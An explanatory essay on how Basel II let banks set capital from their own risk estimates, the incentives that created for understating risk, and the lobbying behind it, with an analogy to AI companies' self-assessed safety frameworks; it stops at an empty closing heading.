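# Capital relief as the incentive behind banks' push for Basel II internal ratings, and what it implies for AI safety frameworks

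## What is bank capital, and what did Basel II's internal ratings change?

Basel II is an international agreement on bank regulation, endorsed in June 2004 by central bank governors and bank supervisors from the Group of Ten (G10) rich industrial countries. It deals mainly with capital, the money a bank raises from shareholders and similar sources that bear losses, rather than the money it borrows. Under earlier rules, regulators set a risk level for each type of loan. Basel II let a bank with its supervisor's approval work out much of its own capital requirement from its internal estimates of risk, and regulators deliberately made the requirement lower than under the simpler alternatives. Regulators came to depend on risk estimates from banks that gained when the estimates were low. A law that gives AI companies relief for adopting their own safety rules may create a similar dependence.

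### Capital on a small balance sheet

A bank with $100 of loans might have raised $92 from depositors, whom it must repay in full, and $8 from shareholders, whom it need not repay. The $8 is its capital, which it has lent out along with the deposits rather than kept in a vault. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the remaining $95 still covers the deposits, and the shareholders' stake shrinks to $3. If they fail to repay $10, the shareholders have nothing left and the bank is $2 short of what it owes depositors.

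Owners nonetheless have a reason to prefer less capital. Suppose the loans earn 5% a year and depositors receive 4%. With $8 of capital, the bank earns $5, pays depositors $3.68 and keeps $1.32, a return of 16.5% on the shareholders' money. With $4 of capital, it keeps only $1.16, but the return is 29%. However, a $5 loss would now make the bank insolvent. In *The Basel Accords*, a report for the US Congress, Eubanks (2006) also pointed out that a capital requirement limits how much profitable business a bank can take on, and that without one, owners might well hold less capital than regulators want.

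In most industries, lenders would object to a borrower having too little capital, because they stand to lose money. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to. Eubanks linked the introduction of deposit insurance in the United States in the 1930s to a long fall in banks' capital ratios, which lasted until the end of the Second World War. An expected government rescue has a similar effect. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues explained in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999) that a strong safety net lowers the risk to shareholders, and that the benefit to the bank grows as its capital falls. The insurance fund or taxpayers then bear any losses beyond the bank's capital, so the public has an interest in banks holding more capital than their owners would choose. However, the Bank for International Settlements warned in *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision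 endorse the publication* (2004) that excessive requirements may constrain lending.

### Basel I and its broad categories

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the G10 central bank governors set up at the end of 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. The committee is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force. Each member country writes them into its own law or regulations, on its own timetable, and may set stricter requirements.

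The Basel Committee's first capital agreement, usually called Basel I, was *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). A bank sorted its assets into broad categories, each with a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%, and multiplied each asset by its weight. The sum was its risk-weighted assets, and from the end of 1992 an international bank had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of that sum. At least half of this capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could include weaker forms such as general reserves against loan losses and some long-term debt.

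A $100 loan to the government of a rich country had a weight of zero and required no capital. A loan of the same size to a bank in such a country had a weight of 20% and required $1.60, a home mortgage (50%) required $4, and a loan to a private company (100%) required the full $8. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the scheme in some form. Jackson and colleagues reported that the average capital ratio of major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, but they could not say how much of the rise came from the rule and how much from investor pressure.

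In the last category, a bank needed $8 of capital per $100 lent whether the company had the best possible credit rating or a poor one, although the weaker company paid a higher rate of interest. A bank could therefore sell its safest corporate loans, replace them with riskier ones, and earn more on the same capital. Jackson and colleagues called this cherry-picking and described it as the oldest way around the rules. It is hard to say how common it was. They found no reliable evidence either way on whether capital requirements had led banks to take more risk, partly because the available data did not show how risky the loans within a category were.

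Securitisation left clearer traces. In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling securities to investors and then uses the borrowers' repayments to pay those investors. If the investors take over the risk, the bank is safer and can reasonably hold less capital. Often they took over very little. Jackson and colleagues worked through the case of a bank with $200 of loans and a capital ratio of 12%:

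- The bank moves $42 of its loans to an outside entity, which raises $40 from investors and borrows $2 from the bank. The bank's $2 absorbs losses first. On good loans, losses above that amount are unlikely, so the bank keeps nearly all the risk it had before. Yet the capital it needs for those loans falls from $3.36 (8% of $42) to $2, and its reported ratio rises to 13.9%.
- If the outside entity makes the loans itself from the start, with the same $2 from the bank behind them, the bank needs only 16 cents of capital and its ratio reaches 15%. A bank that had sold $40 of loans outright and kept no risk at all would report the same 15%.

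By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitise for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper or more varied funding, so the total doesn't measure avoidance of capital requirements. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some large banks the reported capital ratios were losing their meaning, and since the best loans were the most attractive to securitise, the remaining loans could be riskier than the ratio indicated.

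### The Basel II menu

The Basel Committee published its first proposals for a replacement in June 1999, revised them in January 2001 and April 2003, and issued the final text, *Basel II* (2004), in June 2004. Countries could apply most of it from the end of 2006, in practice from 2007, and the most advanced methods a year later, after another round of trial calculations. By mid-2006 the European Union was already putting the agreement into effect, while Eubanks reported that US regulators planned to require it only of some ten to twenty of the largest banks and had postponed their trial run until January 2008.

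Basel II kept the 8% minimum and the definition of capital but changed how risk-weighted assets are measured. It also added a separate charge for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems) and called for closer review by supervisors and more public disclosure. It offered three methods for measuring credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay.

The standardised approach stayed closest to Basel I. Regulators set the risk weights, but the weight on a corporate loan could now depend on the company's rating from an outside agency. Loans to unrated companies generally kept the old weight of 100%, and so the old capital requirement of 8%.

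The two internal ratings-based (IRB) approaches start instead from the bank's own view of the borrower. Suppose a company has a credit line of $10 million and has drawn $6 million of it. The bank judges that the company has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, that it would have drawn $8 million by the time it did, and that the bank would then lose 40% of what it was owed. The 1% is the probability of default (PD), the $8 million is the exposure at default, and the 40% is the loss given default (LGD). The remaining maturity of the loan is a fourth input. Who supplies each number for a corporate loan depends on the version, as the Basel Committee's *Overview of The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003) set out:

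| Input | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Bank | Bank |
| Loss given default | Regulators | Bank |
| Exposure at default | Regulators | Bank |
| Maturity | Regulators, or the bank where the national supervisor so decides | Bank, with some exceptions |

Mortgages, credit cards and other retail lending had no foundation version, so an IRB bank estimated PD, LGD and exposure itself, for pools of similar loans. In every case, a bank calculated its capital requirement by putting its estimates into a formula written by the Basel Committee, rather than choosing the requirement directly.

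A bank needed its supervisor's approval to use its own numbers. To get it, the bank had to show that its rating system distinguished stronger borrowers from weaker ones accurately and consistently. It also had to keep the rating process independent, review it internally, and collect loss data over time. It could use outside data if it showed that the data fitted its own loans. The advanced version had stricter conditions than the foundation version. Even so, the Basel Committee accepted that some variation between banks was inevitable when they supplied their own inputs.

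### Two incentives

Regulators wanted banks to choose the more demanding methods, and they openly offered lower capital requirements as the incentive. While the Basel Committee was still adjusting the proposals, its *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002) said that banks needed "tangible incentives" to adopt the advanced approaches. In 2004, the Bank for International Settlements described "explicit incentives in the form of lower capital requirements". The Committee also intended to keep the total capital requirement across the banking system roughly the same. It could do both only if lower requirements for some banks were matched by higher requirements for others, or if lower charges for credit risk offset the new charge for operational risk.

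The saving gave banks an adoption incentive, meaning a reason to seek approval for internal ratings. For example, a bank that has lent $100 million to companies with no outside rating needs $8 million of capital under the standardised approach. If its borrowers are sound, the bank's honest internal estimates might lower that to $6 million. The bank can therefore hold $2 million less capital without understating its risks, as a reward for building a rating system good enough to win approval.

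Once the bank is approved, it also has an incentive to report low PDs. Suppose it must choose a PD for a group of those borrowers, and its records are consistent with anything between 0.7% and 1.3%. A lower PD means a lower capital requirement, so the bank gains by choosing 0.7%, even if the borrowers are no safer than before. It could also reach a lower PD by lending to safer companies, as the regulators intended, but the formula gives the same relief in either case.

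A bank's incentive to seek approval for internal ratings overlaps with its incentive to understate risk, because a bank deciding whether to apply will rely on the estimates it expects to report. But each incentive needs separate evidence. Proof that banks sought approval to save capital would not establish that they then understated their risks, and a bank that adopted internal ratings for other reasons could still be tempted to understate its risks later.

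Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no capital requirement to reduce. But many of them publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for (such as help with making biological weapons), the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. The developer typically does much of the testing and judging itself, much as an IRB bank estimates its own borrowers' chances of default. A legislature could create an adoption incentive by offering developers that adopt such a framework a safe harbour, a provision that shields a company from liability or from a duty if it meets stated conditions. It is harder to tell whether this relief would also give developers a reason to judge their own models less dangerous than they are, and how far banks' experience under Basel II can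 help answer that.

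## How does a lower estimate of risk become a lower capital requirement?

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to companies that each have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and that it loses 45% of what a defaulting company owes. On average it will lose €4.5 million a year. The bank can cover this expected loss with the interest it charges and with provisions, the sums it sets aside for bad loans. But defaults tend to cluster, and in a severe recession the bank might lose more than €60 million on the same loans. The part of that loss above the average is the unexpected loss, and the IRB formula sets capital against only that part.

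The target in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) is that a bank's losses should exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years. The formula expresses this as a confidence level of 99.9%.

### The formula

For each euro of a corporate loan, the capital requirement K is:

K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × m

z = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R)

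R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

m = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G does the reverse. R is the correlation, M is the maturity in years, and m is the maturity adjustment. (The official version of R has an extra term too small to affect any result.)

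N(z) is the model's estimate of the default rate in the economy's worst year in a thousand. The model treats a company as defaulting when its assets are worth less than it owes. For a company with a PD of 1%, this happens when the value of its assets falls 2.33 standard deviations below average. In that worst year, the company's probability of default rises to about 14%. Subtracting the 1% that the bank already expects leaves 13%, and multiplying by an LGD of 45% gives €58.6 million on the €1 billion of loans.

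The correlation R measures how closely a company's fortunes follow the economy. It falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, because a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. The Basel Committee based these limits on default data from G10 supervisors. It also lowered the correlation by up to four percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million, although it conceded that the evidence on company size was not conclusive.

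The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, because a sound borrower has more time to deteriorate. It is a multiplier that equals 1 for a one-year loan. With a PD of 1%, it is about 1.26 at two and a half years, which brings the requirement to €73.9 million. At five years it is about 1.69, which would bring the requirement to €99 million.

The bank then multiplies K by the exposure and by 12.5 to get its risk-weighted assets. Since 12.5 is one divided by 8%, applying the 8% minimum brings the figure back to €73.9 million. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the 2004 agreement that covers minimum capital, also applies a scaling factor, provisionally 1.06, to all risk-weighted assets for credit risk under the IRB approach. The Basel Committee (2006) later confirmed that factor, which would raise €73.9 million to €78.3 million. The examples below leave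 it out because it adds 6% to every IRB requirement and so does not change the percentage gain from a lower estimate.

Regulators fixed everything in this calculation except PD, LGD, exposure and maturity, and for foundation IRB banks they set most of those too. For these banks, they assigned an ordinary unsecured loan an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the values used in the example.

In the model, the capital required for a loan also does not depend on the bank's other loans. The Committee wanted this because modelling each bank's mix of loans would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. A bank therefore could not reduce its requirement by arguing that its lending was unusually well diversified. For a given set of loans, it could do so only by lowering its estimates of their risk.

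### What a lower PD is worth

Basel I required €80 million of capital for the €1 billion of loans. Under the IRB formula, a PD of 1% gives a risk weight of 92.32% and a requirement of €73.9 million. A PD of 0.5% gives a risk weight of 69.61% and a requirement of €55.7 million. Both risk weights match *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a later copy of the annex to the Basel II text, which is also the source of the other values below.

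| Change in PD | Capital before (€ million) | Capital after (€ million) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 91.9 | 73.9 | 20% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 73.9 | 55.7 | 25% |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 55.7 | 39.6 | 29% |
| 0.10% to 0.05% | 23.7 | 15.7 | 34% |

Not every bank would gain from the formula. The risk weight passes 100% at a PD of just under 1.3%, so a bank whose borrowers have higher PDs would need more capital than under Basel I.

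Halving the PD never halves the capital, partly because the correlation and the maturity adjustment both rise as the PD falls. But the percentage saving is larger for borrowers who already look safe. In euros, the cut from 1% to 0.5% saves more (€18.2 million, against €8.0 million for the cut from 0.10% to 0.05%), but it requires ten times the change in the estimate. Each hundredth of a percentage point saves about €0.4 million in the first case and €1.6 million in the second. Capital rises steeply with PD at first and then more slowly, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) also pointed out in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, so a small adjustment to a model changes capital most for the safest borrowers.

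A lower PD can increase the bank's capital as well as reduce its requirement. Under the rules in *The First Pillar*, an IRB bank must deduct from its capital any expected loss that its provisions don't cover. The bank in the example has provisions of €2.5 million. With a PD of 1%, its expected loss is €4.5 million, so it must deduct €2 million. With a PD of 0.5%, its expected loss is €2.25 million, so it deducts nothing.

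If the bank uses a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, it is also less safe than the rules intend. Leaving the maturity adjustment aside, its capital and provisions would fall short about once in 250 years, rather than once in a thousand. The Basel Committee said it had chosen such a high confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates.

LGD has a simpler effect because it multiplies everything else in the formula, so cutting it by a fifth cuts the capital by a fifth. In the annex's mortgage figures, the risk weight at a PD of 1% is 56.40% with an LGD of 45% and 31.33% with an LGD of 25%, five-ninths as much. For the corporate loans in the example, lowering the LGD estimate from 45% to 36% would reduce the requirement from €73.9 million to €59.1 million. If the bank also lowered its PD estimate to 0.5%, it would need €44.6 million, a little over half of what Basel I required.

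### Choices within the rules

A bank has to estimate PD and LGD from past loans, and it can arrive at lower estimates without saying anything false.

One such choice is how many years of data to use. Basel II required at least five years of data for a PD, and more if the bank had older data that were relevant. Suppose that 0.5% of a bank's borrowers defaulted in each of eight ordinary years and 3% in each of two recession years. The ten-year average is 1%. If both recession years fell in the first five and the bank uses only the last five, the average is 0.5%, and the requirement falls from €74 million to €56 million. The bank would have to argue that the older years were no longer relevant, perhaps because it had since tightened its lending standards, and it might well be right.

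Even with all ten years in the sample, the bank has to decide which of them are typical. Basel II called for a long-run average, and recessions may be less frequent over the long run than two years in ten. If the bank counts only one of the recession years, the PD is 0.75% and the requirement is €66 million.

The definition of default also gives banks some discretion. A borrower is in default when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt, or when the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full. If a bank gives a struggling company easier terms, it has to judge whether the concession is large enough to count as a default. A bank that counts fewer such cases reports a lower PD. Its average LGD should then rise, because the cases it leaves out are the ones in which it lost little. But a foundation bank's LGD is fixed at 45%, so it would keep the whole benefit of the lower PD.

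The hardest part of estimating LGD is judging how much losses rise in a downturn, when the property and other assets securing the loans are worth less. The Basel Committee considered writing a formula to convert average LGDs into downturn ones, as it had done for PDs. It decided that banks' methods were still developing too quickly for a single formula and told advanced IRB banks to make their own downturn estimates. Its July 2005 guidance on making these estimates again favored flexible principles. A bank whose average LGD is 36% could reasonably disagree with its supervisor over whether the downturn figure should be 38% or 45%. On the example loans, the higher figure would require about €11 million more capital.

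Recoveries also take time, and the bank must discount them to their value at the date of default. Suppose it recovers €70 of a €100 loan three years after the default. Discounted at 5% a year, the €70 is worth about €60 and the LGD is 39.5%. At 10% it is worth about €53 and the LGD is 47.4%. The requirement on the example loans would be €65 million at the 5% rate and €78 million at the 10% rate. The Basel II text required banks to take discounting into account but did not set the rate.

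Judgement can also affect an individual company's rating. Behn and colleagues noted that PD models may use qualitative information, such as the quality of a company's management, and that loan officers can override a result they find unreasonable. If loan officers override the model too often, the regulator may ask the bank to revise it.

Basel II had rules to limit this. Banks had to add a margin of conservatism that grew with the likely error in an estimate, compare their PDs with actual defaults every year, and use the same ratings in their own lending decisions. But the size of the margin was itself a matter of judgement. The FDIC's *Basel II and the Potential Effect on Insured Institutions* (2005), an article from the agency that insures US bank deposits, reported on a trial in which 26 US institutions applied the new rules. Regulators found that the institutions' risk estimates for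 the same or similar corporate loans and mortgages differed widely, partly because their data and methods differed. So banks had wide room for judgement. The spread of estimates alone doesn't show that they leaned towards the low end, but Behn and colleagues concluded from German loan records that they did.

### When almost nobody defaults

A bank with 46,000 small business loans and 460 defaults in a year can be fairly confident that the loans' probability of default (PD) is close to 1%. A bank with 460 large corporate borrowers and no defaults has much less evidence, and its observed default rate of zero understates the true PD.

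The Basel Committee's *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005) responded to banks' own questions about the problem. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* sets out one solution, in which the bank uses an upper confidence bound, the highest PD that its record does not rule out at a chosen confidence level. For instance, if the true PD were 0.5%, the probability of seeing no defaults in a year among 460 independent borrowers would be about 10%. A bank with this record would therefore use a PD of 0.5% at a 90% confidence level.

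The bank still has to choose the confidence level, and the choice has a large effect on the result. For €1 billion lent to these 460 companies:

| Confidence level | PD | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15% | €30 million |
| 90% | 0.50% | €56 million |
| 99% | 1.00% | €74 million |

All three rows use the same record and the same method. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, Tasche (2011) noted that banks often debated the confidence level internally and with their supervisors. He suggested avoiding this debate with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about how likely each possible PD is and updates it with the data. If every PD is assumed to be equally likely at the start, 460 borrowers without a default give an estimate of about 0.22%. The estimate depends on the starting assumption, however, and Tasche also considered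 a more conservative one.

More data would only slowly show which estimate is right. With a PD of 0.10%, a bank with 460 borrowers should expect about one default every two years, and with a PD of 0.05%, about one every four years. A few years without a default would be consistent with either estimate. The capital formula is also steepest for these borrowers, so a bank has the most freedom to choose its estimate where a lower one brings the largest percentage saving in capital.

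### What the saving is worth in a year

If a euro of capital costs the bank 10% a year, the return its shareholders expect, and a euro of borrowing costs 4%, then replacing a euro of capital with borrowing saves six cents a year. Lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% frees €18.2 million of capital on the €1 billion of loans, which saves the bank about €1.1 million a year. On €100 billion of similar loans, the saving would be about €109 million a year.

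The six-point gap is an assumption, and a three-point gap would halve the saving. The saving may also shrink as the bank cuts its capital, since shareholders and lenders who bear more risk may ask for a higher return. A bank also may not use the whole reduction. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), by the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, cautioned that healthy banks generally hold capital well above the minimum and that lowering the minimum does not necessarily lower what they hold. For such a bank, part of the benefit is a larger cushion above the minimum, or room to lend more.

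Banks also had to pay to adopt the IRB approach. Nineteen US institutions told regulators that adapting to the advanced rules would cost them an average of about $42 million each, though those that could separate the costs said they would have spent nearly half of that anyway. The seven that estimated running costs put them at an average of $2.4 million a year. Under the same six-point assumption, a bank with $1 billion of loans at a PD of 0.5% would save about $1.5 million a year compared with Basel I, which wouldn't cover even those running costs. A large bank could recover its costs many times over. Once it had built the system and won approval, lowering its estimate of a PD from 1% to 0.5% would add almost nothing to its costs.

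## Was lower capital the reason banks pushed for internal ratings?

On the assumptions used above, a bank with $100 billion of sound corporate loans could save more than $100 million a year by moving from Basel I to internal ratings. The saving was a reason to want internal ratings, though not necessarily the main one. Large banks usually said they wanted capital requirements that matched their risks. If a bank's borrowers were safer than Basel I assumed, a more accurate requirement would also be a lower one, so a request for accuracy could come from either motive. Their actions in 2006 are more informative, because four of the largest banks asked to use a simpler method after US regulators had proposed to limit the saving.

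### The reward regulators offered

The Basel Committee's first proposals, in June 1999, aimed to "at least maintain" the overall level of capital in the banking system. In *From failure to failure*, the political scientist Lall (2012) pointed out that these proposals gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs, as a possibility for some sophisticated banks.

By January 2001 the Committee had a full proposal. *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) gives two reasons for it. Capital requirements based on a bank's own ratings could follow the risk of its loans more closely than requirements based on broad categories. They could also encourage banks to keep improving their risk management, a property the Committee called incentive compatibility.

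The planned capital relief was small at this stage. According to *New Capital Accord*, a summary of the January 2001 proposals, the Committee wanted risk-weighted assets to be 2% to 3% lower under the foundation IRB approach than under the standardised approach. On $100 billion of loans to unrated companies, that would free $160 million to $240 million of capital. If capital again costs six percentage points more than borrowing, the bank would save about $10 million to $14 million a year. At the average costs that US institutions later reported for the advanced rules, even a bank of this size would have needed three and a half to six years to recover its costs, and a bank with $10 billion of loans might not have saved enough to cover the running costs.

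The Committee soon concluded that its draft did not reward banks enough for using internal ratings. On 25 June 2001, after receiving more than 250 comments, it issued *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001). It still wanted the revised standardised approach to leave the average bank's capital requirement unchanged. But it said that capital incentives "should exist" to encourage banks to move to the IRB approaches, and that the evidence so far, including the comments, strongly suggested the proposals needed adjusting. It expected to reduce the foundation IRB requirement for corporate and retail loans, and to require less capital for loans to small and medium-sized companies than it had proposed in January. It also planned to lower the charge for operational risk, which it had meant to account for 20% of regulatory capital.

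The Committee had decided that banks adopting internal ratings should need less capital, found that its draft did not achieve this, and planned to lower the requirement until it did. It did not justify the reduction with new evidence that companies were less likely to default. The saving was therefore not simply the result of a more accurate formula.

There was a reasonable case for rewarding banks that switched. A rating system that met the Committee's conditions was expensive, and part of the benefit would go to supervisors and the public. John Dugan, who supervised the five largest US banks as Comptroller of the Currency, described the benefits at a September 2006 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *An Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2009). He said a common framework would require large banks to improve their controls and let regulators compare banks in ways that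 were then impossible. Susan Bies, a governor of the Federal Reserve, added that the trial calculations were already helping regulators find weaknesses in banks' models. But Dugan also said that large reductions in capital requirements would be unacceptable, and he supported floors to prevent them during the transition. He did not argue that banks should receive lower requirements in return for the benefits he described.

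Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, agreed at the same hearing that complex banks needed complex tools. But she doubted that regulators had to offer lower capital requirements to get banks to adopt them, since regulators could use their supervisory powers to require good risk management. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, thought the original plan had been to measure risk better while broadly preserving capital, and that this had somehow turned into an expectation of a "carrot" for large banks.

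### What the large banks asked for

The main lobby for large banks was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association representing major US and European banks. It had already won one argument about internal models. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard capital charge for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. The IIF objected that the charge ignored the most sophisticated techniques already in use, and in April 1995 the Committee agreed to accept banks' own models.

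Lall dated the start of the IIF's campaign on credit risk to November 1997. The IIF asked regulators to give more recognition to banks' own risk measurements, arguing that these were more sensitive to risk than Basel I's arbitrary weights. Regulators were sceptical at first. In September 1998, at the conference where the Committee announced its review of Basel I, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings, because outsiders could not easily see how they worked. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large US banks were far less advanced than people had assumed.

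The IIF continued to lobby for internal ratings. In February 2000 it published a report with the derivatives industry's trade association that defended the reliability of credit risk models and praised their effectiveness in "maximizing shareholder value". That spring its chairman, Sir John Bond, called on the Committee to recognise internal ratings, saying this would make banks more competitive by "bringing individual banks' capital requirements more in line with actual risks". By the middle of the year, Lall wrote, every member of the Committee had been persuaded, and its working group on credit risk had begun to work informally with the IIF on the details. When the January 2001 draft appeared, the IIF counted internal ratings among seven areas in which the Committee had adopted its recommendations.

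Bond's argument was about accuracy, but it assumed that more accurate capital requirements would be lower. A bank whose requirement rose to match its risks would find it harder to compete. Internal ratings would help a bank only if they lowered its requirement, at least on the loans it most wanted to make.

The lobbyists asked outright for less capital on securitisations. The Committee's 1999 draft gave securities with the top credit rating, AAA, a risk weight of 20%. The European Securitisation Forum, an industry group, later called the proposed weights for IRB banks "excessive", and the IIF called the treatment too stringent. By 2004 the Committee had cut the AAA weight for those banks to 7%, while banks on the standardised approach still faced 20%. An IRB bank therefore needed $560,000 of capital for $100 million of these securities, while a standardised bank needed $1.6 million.

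Yet the banks did not get the system they had first requested. In *New Basel Capital Accord*, Tarullo (2006), a Georgetown law professor writing a book on Basel II, told the Senate hearing that many large banks had wanted to set their capital with their own credit risk models. The Committee refused because it doubted the data and saw no good way to validate the models. Instead, it offered a compromise in which banks supplied the ratings and regulators controlled the formula. The large banks did not reject this, but they criticised each version, often severely. Tarullo did not consider them, as a group, proponents of the advanced IRB approach.

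He thought their attitude changed only when the revisions began to promise large reductions in capital. He inferred that from then on they considered the approach a mediocre way to measure risk but would accept it for a large enough saving. He added that the banks had never said so, and he didn't blame them, since companies normally try to reduce the cost of regulation.

### Did the banks capture the Committee?

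Lall went further than Tarullo and argued that large international banks had captured the negotiations to minimise their capital. He reasoned that shareholders' money costs a bank more than borrowed money, mainly because debt has tax advantages and implicit government guarantees, so a small percentage cut in its capital requirement could be worth billions to a large bank. In his account, a bank could get that cut by reaching the regulators before anyone else. Peter Cooke, the Committee's longest-serving chairman, had helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara.

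Smaller banks and developing countries mostly learned of the plan from the 2001 draft. By then regulators and large banks had invested too much in internal ratings to abandon them. An officer of a US association of community banks told Lall that the modelling approach "was already set in stone" when his members got involved. The Reserve Bank of India complained that banks in developing countries would face higher requirements because they would not qualify for internal ratings. An observer told Lall that when five large developing countries protested at a closed meeting in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the whole process.

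In September 2001 the Committee dropped a proposed charge on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A Committee member from the FDIC later told Lall that the Committee had gone too far on capital relief, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

Kevin Young reached a more cautious conclusion from archives and interviews with participants. In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) accepted that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the regulators, but found that access did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and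 the United States. Success depended heavily on whether businesses were in conflict with one another. Young found several conditions that were necessary for influence, but none was sufficient alone, and the combination that did produce influence was fragile.

A later count by Goldbach gives some support to Young. It compares what nine groups of participants wanted with what the final agreement contained. The Basel II text included 17 of the proposals from transnational banks and rejected 26, a success rate of 40%. US regulators won 18 and lost 18, and the Basel Committee's own proposals did best, with 28 accepted and 17 rejected. But the count gives every issue equal weight, and a bank that lost most of its arguments about definitions could still be content if it won on the level of capital.

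Young's findings weaken Lall's claim that the large banks controlled the outcome. The Committee's refusal to accept full credit risk models is also evidence against complete capture. But neither is much evidence of what the banks wanted, since a bank that failed to get lower capital may have wanted it just as much as one that succeeded. Lall mostly inferred the motive from the banks' general interest in cheap funding and from an outcome that favoured them. The outcome is weak evidence of motive, because the Committee had its own reason for wanting adopters to need less capital.

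### Prestige, consistency and pressure

Banks had other reasons to want internal ratings. At the 2006 Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Thomas Carper asked why a bank would choose the advanced approach if it did not have to. Dugan answered that it was a mark of a large, sophisticated institution, and that banks expected the market to judge them by it. He added that banks already tied capital to risk in their own decisions, and that those with safer loans could benefit from new disclosures. Bies said outsiders could not see into the models banks used day to day, and that investors and customers would have more reason to trust the numbers if regulators checked them against a common standard.

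James Garnett was in charge of adapting Citigroup to Basel II and spoke for the American Bankers Association. He said large banks had supported the agreement because it was meant to provide consistent rules across countries, requirements closer to actual risk, and calculations that a bank could also use to manage itself. The last benefit could have been valuable, since a bank would otherwise have to maintain one system for its managers and another for its supervisor.

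The US version of Basel II did not align capital rules with the way banks measured their own risk. In February 2007, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual (2007) complained in a joint letter to regulators that the proposed rule would require "very costly additional systems" with little bearing on how they measured risk. Tarullo had told the Senate that he expected the largest banks to keep using their own models for business and run the official calculation alongside them, because the regulators' formula was not tailored to any particular bank.

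Pressure from supervisors also makes it harder to infer banks' motives from their adoption of the advanced approach. About a dozen of the largest US banks would have to use it. Banks elsewhere had a choice, and Dugan and Bies both reported that the largest foreign banks, including the Japanese ones, all seemed to be choosing the advanced methods. They might have done so to save capital, but also to protect their reputation. Once its main competitors had announced that they would use the advanced approach, a large bank might have worried about how it would look on the standardised one. If the advanced approach offered both lower capital and prestige, we cannot tell from a bank's choice which it valued more.

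### The request for the standardised approach

After a trial calculation projected large reductions in capital, US regulators drafted a rule in 2006 that limited how far requirements could fall. The advanced approach remained compulsory for the largest banks, so they would still have had the prestige, the disclosures and the more detailed measurement, but much less of the capital saving.

The draft circulated from March, and by the summer Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual had met the FDIC to argue for a choice of methods, including the standardised approach. *ABA backs use of Basel II standardised approach in US*, a trade-press article, named the four banks and reported that the American Bankers Association had written to regulators to support them. The association warned that many banks saw Basel II becoming an exercise that gave them "little, if any, opportunity"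 to benefit from "a more risk-efficient employment of capital". In September FDIC staff told the agency's board that regulators had recently received written requests to let the largest banks use the standardised approach. The regulators then invited public comment on the idea.

The four banks also attacked the limits themselves. American Banker's *4 Big Banks Detail Basel Objections* reported that, on the eve of the Senate hearing, they sent the committee's leaders a six-page memo objecting to the leverage ratio and to restrictions on how quickly capital could drop. The leverage ratio is an existing US rule that sets minimum capital as a share of total assets, regardless of their risk. In January 2007 the four banks took their complaints to the White House. Other banks then joined in, and American Banker's *Bankers Maintain Criticisms of U.S. Version of Basel II* reported that an overwhelming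 number of large banks wanted the standardised option.

Tarullo saw this as a second change of attitude with the same cause as the first. The banks would no longer get the large capital reductions they had counted on, but would still have to pay for the system. So it was rational for them to ask for a method that would save them less capital but cost much less to run. He recommended that regulators grant the request and keep the limits.

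At the hearing, Senator Richard Shelby asked Garnett what benefits the banks had expected and whether lower capital was one of them. Garnett replied that there had been no such expectations "whatsoever at the outset of Basel II". The Committee's early plans make this plausible. In January 2001 it planned a reduction of only 2% to 3% for foundation IRB banks, and by June it had concluded that its draft needed further cuts to provide an incentive. Tarullo's account is consistent with Garnett's here, because he thought the banks warmed to the approach only later. But Garnett's answer covers only the start of the process, not what banks had come to expect by 2006.

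### Accuracy or lower capital?

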